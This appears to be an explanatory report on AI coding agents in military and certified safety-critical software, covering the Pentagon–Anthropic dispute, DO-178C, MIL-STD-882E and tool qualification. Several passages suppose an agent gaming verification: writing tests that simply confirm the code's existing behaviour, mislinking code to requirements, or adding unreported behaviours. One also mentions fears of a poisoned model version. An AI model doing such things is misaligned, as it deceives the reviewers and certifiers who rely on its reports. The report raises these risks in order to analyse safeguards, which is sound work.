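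The lag is much longer when counted from public release. ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, three years and nine months before it reached GenAI.mil. Claude was released in March 2023 and reached classified networks about 20 months later. Both figures include long periods before the Pentagon had decided to buy anything, so they overstate how long approval itself takes. Claude reached the more sensitive networks faster than ChatGPT reached an unclassified one. Anthropic had a partner, Palantir, that already ran software inside secure military networks and could host the model there.

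Neither calculation measures how old a model is by the time military engineers can use it. That would require the release date of the exact version behind each product, but the department describes ChatGPT Mil by its features without naming the model version. If a vendor released a new version every three months and each took seven months to reach the user, two newer versions would be on public sale by the time each one arrived. Later approvals may go faster because the assessors will already know the supplier and its hosting arrangements. Moving from IL5 to a secret network could add time, but no public dates yet show how much.

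### Anthropic and the dependence on a supplier

The Pentagon can block a supplier's access to a model that is already running, but it still needs someone to train the next one. Its dispute with Anthropic was largely about this dependence. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address.

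On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the same day that he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government usually applies to foreign suppliers. He signed the formal decision on 3 March. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave its organisations 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks.

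Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the department's reasons in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that its terms would constrain the department beyond what the law requires, and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a real operation. Anthropic replied that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model after handing it over, and that its usage policy is a contract term it has no technical means to enforce. Its chief executive had also told the department that the company did not object to the operation. The government later stopped relying on the remote-shutdown argument and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version.

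On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic. It found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond, and applied a law about sabotage by an "adversary" too broadly. The government conceded in that case that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its argument depended on whether it could trust the company.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result on 25 September, because Hegseth had also used a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. Two of the three judges held that it requires no bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the majority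 wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority also gave weight to evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at subversion and deception, which would not include a contractor that openly enforces limits on its product.

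The courts largely agree on the technical facts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after deployment. The appeals court considered the company's influence over training and future versions sufficient for the designation. By the court's reasoning, even a perfect air gap would not remove the risk, because the department has to either accept new versions or keep using an increasingly outdated model. The same reasoning could apply to any AI company that both trains a model and limits its use.

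As of late November, the California court's permanent injunction blocks one designation. The other remains in force, so National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat that one as an active requirement. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

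According to Mondaq, the department had until 30 September to end all its Anthropic-related activities, and the Pentagon does not appear to have confirmed that it met this deadline. Contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Steptoe reports that the department has told some contractors to remove these products from certain systems and deliverables. Such an instruction would cover Claude itself, but probably not ordinary code that Claude wrote before the ban, since that code contains no Anthropic product. A cautious contractor would ask whether the code is covered, especially if its evidence package lists Claude as the model that wrote a safety-critical function.

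A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple. The work around the model takes longer, because teams have to rebuild their connections and working habits, and the replacement must pass its own security reviews. Kahn says that even installing Microsoft Office can take months in the department. She also worries that people will keep checking for Claude's characteristic mistakes while the new model makes different ones. In code review, for example, a reviewer who has learned that one model tends to mix up units may not notice when another leaves out error checks.

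The department hopes to avoid depending on one company by offering several models. This would help a missile program only if at least two of them were authorized on its own secret network and its engineers had already run those models through the same coding tests.

### Whether air gaps keep coding agents out

An AI coding agent can edit files and run tests entirely within a secret network if the model, code, compiler and tests are all there, although people sometimes argue that air gaps rule out such tools. Claude's use on classified networks shows that a commercial language model can run there. There is much less evidence for coding agents. The Pentagon has asked for tools that can run on disconnected networks, but no public record shows a large group of developers using one on a secret network.

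A contractor can avoid some of the delay by using an *open-weight* model, one whose developer publishes the weights for download. The contractor can run it on its own servers without sending prompts to a vendor. It can also keep the same version for as long as a product needs it, because the developer cannot withdraw a copy that is already on the isolated network. The Pentagon seems interested in open-weight models as well as closed ones, since the companies in the May agreements include Reflection, which Martin describes as a start-up that makes powerful open-source AI.

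The contractor would still have to buy processors, pass a security assessment, obtain an authorization and carry the file onto the isolated network. The origin of the weights would matter too, and a model from a Chinese company would probably meet strong resistance. Nobody can rule out a hidden behaviour by reading 400 billion numbers, so the government's worry about a poisoned version applies to a downloaded model as much as to one from a contracted supplier. An open-weight model may also be weaker than the best closed ones. For the overshooting missile, though, a weaker model that can read the secret log may well find the fault before a stronger one that cannot.

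## How authorities grade software by the harm it could do

Suppose a coding agent on the secret network works out why the missile overshot and writes a correct repair. The program office still needs evidence that the repair is correct, and how much it asks for depends mostly on the harm a wrong repair could do. Civil and military authorities both estimate how badly a failure could hurt people and use that estimate to give the software a *criticality level*. At higher levels, the makers have to produce more evidence, and someone who did not do the work has to do more of the checking.

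Independent checking matters because an engineer who misreads a requirement while writing code will probably misread it again while testing. IEEE's *Software Safety* says most safety standards mandate verification by a separate party. That is true for the most dangerous software, but the rules often let engineers check their own work on less dangerous software.

### The five levels in aviation

DO-178C is the main guidance for software on civil aircraft. The American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, completed it in 2011. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA report for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), traces it back to 1982 and records that the committee's terms of reference called for objectives that do not depend on a particular technology. This helps explain why DO-178C has no rule that a person must write the code.

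The guidance is not law. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, lets a company show compliance in another way if the result is equally safe and EASA approves it for that product. A company that chooses DO-178C should satisfy every objective for its software's level. An *objective* is a result the company has to demonstrate, for example that the source code complies with the detailed requirements. The FAA's policy is technically almost the same.

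Safety engineers set the level by assessing how a software malfunction would affect the aircraft. They follow separate guidelines, which Ansys' *What is DO-178C* identifies as ARP4754B.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision |
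| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No coverage rule |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | No coverage rule |

The counts come from *Enhancing DO-178C Compliance in Safety-Critical Software* (Zrelli, 2025). Rapita Systems, a vendor in this field, gives the same totals but lists 33, 21, 8 and 5 objectives with independence at levels A to D, three more at each level. Rapita may have counted as independent the three DO-178C objectives on dealing with the certification authority, which apply at all four levels. The lower figures fit DO-178C's own tables better, because at levels C and D those tables require independence only for quality assurance, which has five objectives at level C and two at level D.

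Level A adds only two objectives to level B: the strictest coverage rule and a check on any machine code that the compiler added without a counterpart in the source. But level A also requires independence for twelve more objectives, so the main difference is who does the checking. The largest drop in evidence comes between levels C and D, where 36 objectives no longer apply. At level D, EASA does not count the source code as part of the certified design.

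At level C, the quality assurance staff who audit whether the team followed its plans have to be independent, but the engineer who wrote the code may also review and test it. So a coding agent that tested its own level C code would not break the independence rule, although the company would still have to satisfy all 62 objectives.

At levels A and B, much of the verification has to be independent, which Zrelli describes as verification by a person other than the developer. DO-178C's glossary also mentions a person, but it allows a tool to do the equivalent of the human check. In most cases the company would first have to qualify that tool, which means showing that it can be trusted.

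The wording is hard to apply when an agent writes the code. An engineer who instructed the agent did not type the code and could claim to be independent of it. But if the engineer misread the requirement, the instructions contain that error, and the engineer's review will probably miss it. To serve the rule's purpose, the company would have to treat that engineer as a developer and have someone else check the code. Where independence applies, DO-178C also calls for different people to write the code and its low-level tests. It does not address two copies of one model, like the instances of Claude that wrote and reviewed Bun's new code.

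Under DO-178C, a company has to disclose an agent's role early, because it writes a plan for certification at the start, along with plans that describe its development methods and tools, and the authority can question them. EASA lets companies with an approved process under the previous version, DO-178B, keep using that process for new software, but only if the development environment has not changed significantly. Handing most of the coding to an agent would probably count as a significant change and so require the company to move to DO-178C. EASA is more lenient about changes to older approved software, and accepts improvements to the tools if the company records them in revised plans.

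### Tracing code to requirements

On a hypothetical airliner, wing panels called spoilers rise after touchdown to press the aircraft onto its wheels. If they all rose just before touchdown, the aircraft could drop onto the runway, so the software that controls them is level A.

Engineers begin with a requirement for the whole aircraft, that the spoilers rise only on the ground. From this they write a *high-level requirement* that the software shall extend the spoilers when both main landing-gear legs are compressed, or when the wheels are turning at landing speed. AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance* explains a high-level requirement as the expected behaviour of the complete software, whatever its internal structure. Engineers then write *low-level requirements* for the coder to work from. These specify what each component does, such as which sensor it reads and what wheel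 speed counts as landing speed.

The team records links between each requirement, the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. Engineers use these links to find requirements that lack code or tests, as well as code with no matching requirement, which makes the program do something nobody asked for.

The guidance does not require a person to create these links, and an agent can write them as quickly as it writes the code. But each link is only a claim that the code and the requirement belong together. If an agent linked a stray function to the nearest plausible requirement, the record would look complete and the function would escape notice. At level A, an independent person or tool has to check the source code against the low-level requirements.

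Some code is justified even though no higher requirement calls for it. For example, the sensor on a landing-gear leg may flicker as the wheels bounce, so the coder decides that the leg must stay compressed for half a second before the software treats it as compressed. That delay affects how the aircraft behaves. DO-178C calls such a decision a *derived requirement*, and the team has to write it down and report it to the engineers responsible for system safety. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own engineers, places derived requirements under coordination between the system and software processes.

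The safety engineers may see a problem the coder could not. An airliner landing at 70 metres per second travels another 35 metres during the half-second delay, which matters on a short wet runway. The engineers can accept the delay, shorten it or ask for a better sensor.

Derived requirements could be especially difficult with AI-written code. An agent may add a delay, a default value or a retry because similar programs usually have one, without mentioning it. A human coder can also forget to report a decision, but can usually explain it when a reviewer asks. The company could instruct the agent to list every behaviour it added, and have a separate reviewer search the code for any it left out. DO-178C would allow this, since it requires the team to report the decisions but does not require a person to make them.

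### The coverage rule for level A

Once the tests pass, the team measures *structural coverage*, which is how much of the program the tests exercised. Level A requires the strictest form, *modified condition/decision coverage*, in which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

The spoiler software extends the panels if (A and B) or C is true. A means the left leg is compressed, B means the right leg is compressed, and C means the wheels are turning at landing speed. The three conditions can combine in eight ways, but four tests are enough.

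| Test | A: left leg compressed | B: right leg compressed | C: wheels turning | Spoilers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Extend |
| 2 | False | True | False | Stay down |
| 3 | True | False | False | Stay down |
| 4 | False | True | True | Extend |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and their outcomes differ, so A can change the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 2 and 4 for C. A decision with ten independent conditions would need at least 11 tests, compared with 1,024 to cover every combination.

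Level B requires only that each decision be tested as both true and false, so tests 1 and 2 would be enough. If the coder had left out "or C", both tests would still pass. At level A, test 4 would expose the omission, because the spoilers would stay down.

Full coverage can still miss an error in the logic. Suppose the coder wrote an *exclusive or*, which is true when exactly one side is true. All four tests would give the right answer, and each condition would still change the outcome by itself. But in an ordinary landing, when both legs are compressed and the wheels are turning, the program would keep the spoilers down. Fifteen wrong logical functions would pass these four tests, because the other four combinations remain untested.

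A competent team would probably catch this error, because DO-178C requires engineers to derive tests from the requirements, and a tester who read the spoiler requirement would surely try an ordinary landing. The team then measures coverage to see whether those tests exercised all the code, since the verification must itself be verified, according to AdaCore's summary of the process. A gap in coverage may reveal a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there.

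An agent could easily reverse this order. It could read the finished code, search for inputs that satisfy the coverage rule, and record whatever the program does as the expected result. The report would show full coverage, but the tests would only confirm the program's existing behavior. With the exclusive-or error, the agent might add a test for an ordinary landing and record "stay down" as the correct answer.

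Coverage also does not detect missing code. If the decision should have included the aircraft's height above the runway, measuring coverage of A, B and C would not reveal the omission. Nor does testing C as both true and false show that the chosen wheel speed is right. At level A the coverage check must be independent, but a tool normally does the measuring, and the guidance does not require anyone to do it by hand.

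Holloway and Graydon tried to write out the argument that meeting DO-178C's objectives makes software safe. They found that it depends fundamentally on the system requirements and on a separate safety process, so a team could satisfy every software objective and still miss a wrong requirement like the one for the brake controller. They also found it hard to discern the reasoning that connects the evidence to the conclusions. This makes it harder to decide what should change when an AI writes the code, because a regulator first has to work out which assumptions about human strengths or weaknesses lie behind each objective.

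### How the US military grades software

The American military's counterpart is *MIL-STD-882E*, a 2012 system safety standard that covers both hardware and software. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists Change 1, an amended version from September 2023, as current. DeLuca and Vega's Pentagon briefing, *MIL-STD-882E* (2024), connects that change with the department's plan to reduce harm to civilians. By then a working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard and was considering a revision, to be called MIL-STD-882F. The existing standard remains in use, and in May 2026 a local supplement to the U.S. Air Force's safety rules, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), applied a modified version of the software grades.

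For hardware, the standard combines the severity of an accident with its probability. For software, it replaces probability with how much control the software has, because engineers can seldom estimate how often a single software function will fail and cannot take the figure from past experience.

Accidents are graded by severity on a four-level scale. In the 2012 text, an accident is Catastrophic if it could kill or permanently disable someone, or cost $10 million or more. It is Critical if it could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, or cost between $1 million and $10 million. It is Marginal if it could cause lost working days, and Negligible if it could cause only lesser harm. Environmental damage can also raise the grade.

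The *software control category* runs from 1, for software that acts alone, to 5, for software that does not affect safety. Engineers look up the category and the severity in a matrix, which gives a criticality index from 1 to 5.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware with no chance of safe intervention | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
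| 2, semi-autonomous | Controls it but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or shows information that needs immediate action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3, redundant | Has several independent safeguards around its commands or information | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, influential | Gives safety-related information that needs no action to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5, no safety impact | Neither controls nor informs anything that matters to safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

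At index 1, which requires the most work, the program has to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At index 2 it no longer has to analyse the code, and at index 3 it no longer has to analyse the design either. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing further once safety engineers have confirmed the grade.

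The missile's guidance module steers by itself after launch. If nobody can stop it safely, it is in category 1. The severity is Catastrophic because an error could kill the crew of a friendly aircraft. That combination gives an index of 1. Adding one independent safeguard with time to act could move the module to category 2, but the index would still be 1. The program would need several independent safeguards before it could omit analysis of the code.

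A depot for the same missile uses a program that forecasts how many packing crates to order. A wrong forecast wastes money but hurts nobody, so the function is in category 5 and its index is 5. Suppose the depot asks an agent to extend the program to also tell technicians when each rocket motor is too old to fire safely. An old motor might explode. If technicians also inspect each motor and check a date stamped on its case, the new function probably belongs in category 3, which gives an index of 2. The depot now needs an analysis of the requirements, architecture and design, even though everyone still considers the program logistics software.

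MIL-STD-882E defines the categories but gives little guidance on assigning them. In *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems*, Tran, Tran and Tran (2022) propose a method that starts every safety-related function in category 1 and moves it to a less demanding category only if its design justifies the change. Code shared by several functions takes the category of the function with the most control. If the depot program and the guidance module used the same routine for calculating time, an agent that edited it for the depot would be editing category 1 code.

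Tran and colleagues also set a high standard for redundancy. Independent controllers must come from different development efforts, use different sources of data, and decide, act and fail separately. It is doubtful whether two controllers written by the same model would qualify, since the model might have made the same mistake in both. A program that used AI to write its backup controller could then be unable to justify category 3 and have to do more analysis.

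MIL-STD-882E assigns the analysis and testing to "the program" and doesn't require a person to read the code. If the team omits any of the work required for index 1, the most dangerous code, it must record a High risk and refer it to the program manager, whom the standard defines as a designated government individual. The manager can pay for the missing work or prepare a formal acceptance of the risk. A representative of the people who will use the weapon must agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk. The standard therefore protects the human role in approval most clearly, and an official can decide to forgo full analysis of even the most dangerous code.

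The Department of War's September 2026 instruction does not define "safety-critical", but a program could use the definition in MIL-STD-882E. Under that standard, a function is safety-critical if its failure would directly cause a Catastrophic or Critical accident. The Critical grade starts at $1 million of damage, so a function that could wreck an unmanned vehicle with nobody nearby may qualify. A program that adopted this definition would need human approval for AI-written changes to a good deal of software that threatens only equipment.

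### Standards in other industries

MIL-STD-882E requires a program to analyse the design but gives little guidance on which measures suit each level of risk. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) suggests borrowing from the car industry's standard to fill this gap. Most other safety-critical industries have their own standard.

| Standard | Field | Grades, lowest to highest | Edition and revision work | Who must check |
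|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Industrial control systems | SIL 1 to 4 | Second edition, 2010; third in preparation | For the safety assessment, an independent person at SIL 1, rising to an independent organisation at SIL 4 |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | ASIL A to D | Second edition, 2018; third in preparation | For key reviews, a different person, rising to another department or organisation |
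| IEC 62304 | Medical device software | Class A to C | 2006, amended 2015; second edition in preparation | The manufacturer, with no general rule of independence |
| EN 50716 | Railways | Basic integrity, then SIL 1 to 4 | 2023; replaced EN 50128 and EN 50657 | People in separate roles, including an independent assessor |

SIL stands for *safety integrity level*, and ASIL is the automotive version. Anyone who moves between industries can misread the labels, because class A is the least dangerous medical software while level A is the most dangerous aircraft software.

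The standards also base their grades on different factors. Carmakers using ISO 26262 consider how severe an injury could be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and whether the driver could still avoid the accident. A failure in anti-lock braking gets a higher grade if an ordinary driver would lose control. Under IEC 62304, a safeguard outside the software can lower the software's class. An infusion pump that could deliver a fatal dose might need less evidence for its software if a separate mechanical valve limited the flow.

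EN 50716 comes closest of the four standards to requiring a human author. It describes the implementer, who writes the code, as a role requiring particular skills, alongside roles such as tester, verifier and validator. A railway supplier could still argue that an engineer who directs an agent and understands its output fills the implementer's role. The other standards mostly require people or organisations to carry out independent assessment and take responsibility, and let the company decide how to produce the code.

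Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, takes a much stricter view. In *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), a message to other safety engineers, he gives a "quick answer" of no to the question of whether code from a language model can satisfy DO-178C, IEC 61508 or ISO 26262. The software part of IEC 61508 alone has more than 50 documentation requirements, and he argues that nobody would believe model output stating that they had all been met. As far as he knows, none of the standards provides for such code.

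He is right that a model's claim of compliance is not evidence of compliance. But the company has to meet the documentation requirements, and its engineers could check documents drafted by an agent just as they check those of a junior colleague. These standards generally say what a company must show about its code without saying who must write it, so the absence of a provision for AI-written code is not a ban. His objection is strongest where the documents are supposed to record human understanding, such as the reasons for a design. An agent can write a plausible reason after the fact, and a reviewer may be unable to tell whether it played any part in the design.

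Ladkin also says that many of the people revising IEC 61508 are working on ISO/IEC 22440, which will cover neural networks inside safety-critical systems. Because that document is about learned components, a company whose AI agent writes an ordinary valve controller for a chemical plant will still have to satisfy the software part of IEC 61508.

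## Whether an AI code generator must be qualified as a tool

A company that wants a coding agent to write aircraft software needs little evidence about the agent itself if it checks everything the agent produces as thoroughly as it would check a person's code. If it wants to skip some of those checks because it trusts the agent, it must first show the certification authority that the trust is justified, a process called *tool qualification*.

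Rapita Systems explains that DO-178C requires a company to qualify any automated tool it uses to meet an objective, unless the company verifies the tool's output. In a non-binding paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) applies the same principle to AI tools. It says a tool "may not require qualification" if an organisation fully and independently verifies its output. An organisation that relies on unverified output in safety-related work should qualify the tool to a level that fits the risk. AI-written code can therefore be used in a certified airliner without qualifying the model that wrote it, provided the code is verified.

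Compilers are already treated this way. A compiler translates source code into machine code, and a bug in it could put an error into any program it compiles. Aircraft makers still seldom qualify their compilers, because they test the machine code the compilers produce.

But verifying everything takes a lot of human time. If an agent writes 10,000 lines in an afternoon and a reviewer can carefully check 100 lines an hour, the review takes 100 hours, the same as if a person had written the code. The company saves only on the writing, which is usually a small part of the cost of level A software. To save much more, it has to qualify a tool so that people can do less of the verification.

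### The criteria and levels in DO-330

DO-330 is the tool qualification guidance that accompanies DO-178C. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, reports that the committee that wrote DO-330 wanted to encourage automated tools because they can be more reliable than people at certain kinds of analysis. The committee still required assurance that a tool is at least as dependable as the manual work it replaces.

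How much assurance a tool needs depends on the software level and on the harm the tool could do, which DO-178C assesses with three criteria. Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software, because they could introduce an error into it. A code generator is the usual example. Criteria 2 and 3 cover tools that can only miss an error.

Suppose an analysis program searches the spoiler software for possible divisions by zero. If the company uses it only to replace a reviewer looking for the same fault, the program falls under criterion 3. If the company also cancels the tests that would have fed a zero into the software, criterion 2 applies, because the company is using the program's result to justify dropping a different check. As Pothon points out, DO-178C relies on several layers of checking, and this use of a tool removes one.

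The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) matches the criteria and software levels to five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the strictest.

| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: miss an error, when its result also justifies dropping another activity | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
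| Criterion 3: miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

At TQL-5, the company writes *tool operational requirements*, which state what it needs the tool to do, and shows that the installed tool meets them. It needs no evidence about how the vendor developed the tool. At TQL-4, the tool's own requirements have to describe everything it does, and someone has to verify that the tool complies with them. Pothon compares the effort of qualifying a code generator to that of developing the aircraft software. The qualification applies only to the aircraft system whose certification plan names the tool. The company can reuse the evidence on its next project but has to justify the qualification again.

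### Tool classes for cars and industrial controls

Under ISO 26262, a carmaker gives each tool a *tool confidence level* (TCL). The level depends on whether a fault in the tool could introduce or miss a safety-related error, and on how likely the rest of the process is to prevent or catch that error. If a fault could not introduce or miss such an error, or the carmaker is highly confident of preventing or catching it, the tool gets TCL1 and needs no qualification. Medium confidence gives TCL2, and anything lower gives TCL3.

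A carmaker with an independent reviewer and a thorough bench test could probably justify TCL1 for the agent that changed 20 to 10 in the brake controller. It would struggle to do so if its only check were tests the agent had written. At TCL2 and TCL3, the carmaker can qualify a tool by showing a record of past use, assessing how the vendor developed it, validating the tool itself, or proving that the vendor followed a safety standard. ISO 26262 favours the last two methods for software whose failure would be most dangerous. AI companies do not develop their general-purpose models under safety standards, so only validation remains of those two.

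IEC 61508 classifies tools by how they can affect the running program. Class T1 tools, such as text editors, contribute nothing to it. Class T2 tools check the program and could miss a fault, while class T3 tools produce output that ends up in the program. An agent that only reviews code would be in T2, and one that writes code would be in T3. A company using a T3 tool needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation. Without that evidence, the company must have effective measures to control failures that the tool's faults could cause. Checking the agent's output could be part of those measures, but the agent would still be in T3.

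### How SCADE's code generator qualified

Aircraft makers have used qualified code generators for years. One of the best known is part of Ansys's SCADE Suite and can meet TQL-1. Engineers draw block diagrams in SCADE, and the generator turns each diagram into a C program.

Deciding when to extend the spoilers would take two blocks. An AND block combines the signals from the left and right legs, and an OR block combines the result with the wheels-turning signal. Each block has one exact meaning and a fixed translation into C. The SCADE language also leaves out many features that make ordinary programs hard to predict. For example, a diagram cannot allocate more memory in flight, and every loop has a fixed maximum number of steps.

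Because the language is so narrow, the vendor can state exactly what the generator should do. In the process Pothon describes, the tool requirements list every rule for translating the input into source code. Reviewers check that the rules are right, and tests check that the generator follows them. In return, the company that uses the generator gets credit for six of DO-178C's objectives on source code, including compliance with the low-level requirements. It must still measure the program's longest running time and memory use, and confirm that the generator processed every input file. Depending on how it sets up the qualification, it may also be able to replace some of the usual low-level tests with tests on a representative set of diagrams. The vendor and the company do most of this work once, whereas they would have to repeat a manual review for each new version of the software.

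The qualification covers only the translation from diagram to code, so people still have to check the diagram. As Pothon puts it, "What is in the model is in the code", where the model is the diagram. If an engineer drew an exclusive-or block by mistake, the generator would correctly translate it into a program that keeps the spoilers down in an ordinary landing.

English requirements leave open details that a diagram has to settle. The spoiler requirement, for example, does not mention the half-second delay for a flickering leg sensor. A SCADE engineer settles the matter by drawing the delay or leaving it out. A coding agent working from the English sentence has to make that choice itself, and no translation rule makes either option correct.

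### A language model against the same demands

*Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), a set of slides from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, expresses doubt that an AI tool can earn certification credit without human involvement. It argues that qualification depends on predictability, while AI results are probabilistic, and concludes that a human has to stay involved until the qualification standard changes.

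A company can avoid changing versions by downloading an open-weight model and keeping the same file for the whole project. It would also have to freeze the agent's standing instructions, the program that runs the model and any documents the agent may search, since a change to any of them could change the code. If the company later switched to a newer model, DO-330 would require an analysis of what to verify again, as it does for any change to a tool. The vendor of an ordinary code generator can argue that a new rule for AND blocks does not affect the other rules. Retraining a model can change any of its answers, so the company would probably have to repeat the whole evaluation.

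Engineers can also remove random variation from a language model's output. A model writes a program piece by piece, usually drawing each piece at random from several likely candidates, but it can be set to always take the most likely one. Small differences may remain, because computers round the results of additions and a busy server may add the same numbers in a different order. A company can remove these too by running the model on its own hardware with software designed to prevent them. The older DO-178B let companies qualify only deterministic tools, meaning those that give the same output for the same input in the same environment. A model set up this way could meet that definition.

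An AI code generator could make the same mistake every time, and a slightly different wording of the requirement might produce a different program. In *AI as Consumer and Participant*, Ji (2026) gave Claude a sample braking requirement from the specification of SysML, a language for describing engineered systems. It required a car to stop from 100 km/h within 10 metres, assuming poor road conditions. Claude correctly worked out that this would take a deceleration of about 3.9 times the acceleration of gravity, more than tyres can deliver. When Ji asked for a more detailed requirement for the brakes, Claude wrote one but warned that no brake system could meet it.

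The specification gave no reason for the 10 metres, so Claude relied on knowledge of tyres and physics from its training. Ji argues that another version or prompt would give a different answer, and that nothing in the engineering record could settle which was right, though he did not test this by comparing versions. The example still shows why qualification suits these models badly. A qualified translator would have passed on the impossible figure without flagging it. Claude caught it by using knowledge that was not in the specification, and the same ability allows a model to fill gaps in a requirement with guesses.

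A record of faults would help, though less than with ordinary tools. Even at TQL-5, a company has to analyse the tool's known problems and how they might affect its intended use. If a compiler mishandles one kind of arithmetic, the vendor can publish the fault and programmers can avoid that arithmetic. A company could log every fault its reviewers find in an agent's code and learn, for example, that the agent mixes up units in one function out of 500. But it could not tell from the log which function will contain the next mix-up, so it could not use the log to decide which functions to leave unread.

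The hardest problem is that nobody has a specification for turning English requirements into programs. A company could write the operational requirement in one sentence: for any low-level requirement, the tool shall produce source code that complies with it. To show that the agent meets it, engineers would have to judge the agent's code for a sample of requirements and argue that the sample represents every requirement the agent will receive. SCADE's vendor can make that argument because SCADE, unlike English, has a finite list of blocks and rules.

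Some of the usual evidence would also mean little. At TQL-1, the company has to measure how much of the tool's code its tests exercise. The program that runs a language model mostly multiplies and adds numbers, so a few prompts might exercise nearly all of it but reveal very little about the weights, which determine the answers.

Human programmers have no such specification either, which is why DO-178C requires other people to check their work. An agent might make fewer mistakes than the average engineer and still be impossible to qualify as a code generator at Level A.

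A new standard could accept other evidence, such as measured error rates, but its drafters would have to decide what rate is low enough. Some of this work has begun. The draft of ISO/IEC 22440 mainly concerns learned components, but it has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), so it may eventually affect coding agents too. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists trustworthy AI tools among the European regulator's work for 2024 to 2027.

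Until then, a company can give the agent a job whose output is easier to check. An agent could draw the SCADE diagram, engineers could review it, and the qualified generator could produce the C. Nobody would have to qualify the agent, and the engineers would review a couple of blocks instead of the generated code. An agent could also write an ordinary code generator with fixed rules, which the company could qualify like one that people had written. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) studied a similar shortcut for tools that prove properties of software, in which a company qualifies a separate program that checks the proofs instead of the tool that finds them.

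### AI as writer, tester and reviewer at level A

Suppose a company uses AI to develop the spoiler software. What it has to qualify depends on which checks people still carry out.

| What the AI does | What the company has to qualify | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the code | Nothing, if people verify all of it | Review the code, write the tests, examine the coverage |
| Also writes the tests | Nothing more, if people check the tests; otherwise the test writer | Review the code, check the expected results |
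| Also reviews the code, and nobody repeats the review | The reviewer | Settle the requirements, gather evidence about the reviewer, approve the software |

When the AI only writes code, an independent engineer has to review it as level A requires. Conventional tools can do some of this review. For example, a qualified checker can confirm that code written by an unqualified agent follows the company's coding rules. According to Pothon, a company that relies on such a checker should consider whether the checker covers every objective the company claims, whether it is set up properly, whether a single error could affect both tools, and whether the unqualified tool could interfere with the checker. A conventional checker would seldom share an error with a language model, because the two work so differently.

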